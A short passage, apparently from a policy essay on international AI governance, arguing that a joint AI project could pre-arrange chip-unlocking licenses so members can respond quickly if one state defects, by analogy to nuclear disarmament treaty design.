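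The members could reduce that risk by making the restraints depend on everyone's compliance. Brookings (2012) argued that a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons would need clear rules for how major powers might rearm if someone broke it. A joint AI project could similarly prepare licenses in advance that would unlock the other members' chips if one member broke out. A defector would still face a long breakout time, but its former partners could respond quickly. The members would have to decide beforehand who could declare a breakout, because a false alarm would unlock every site at once.
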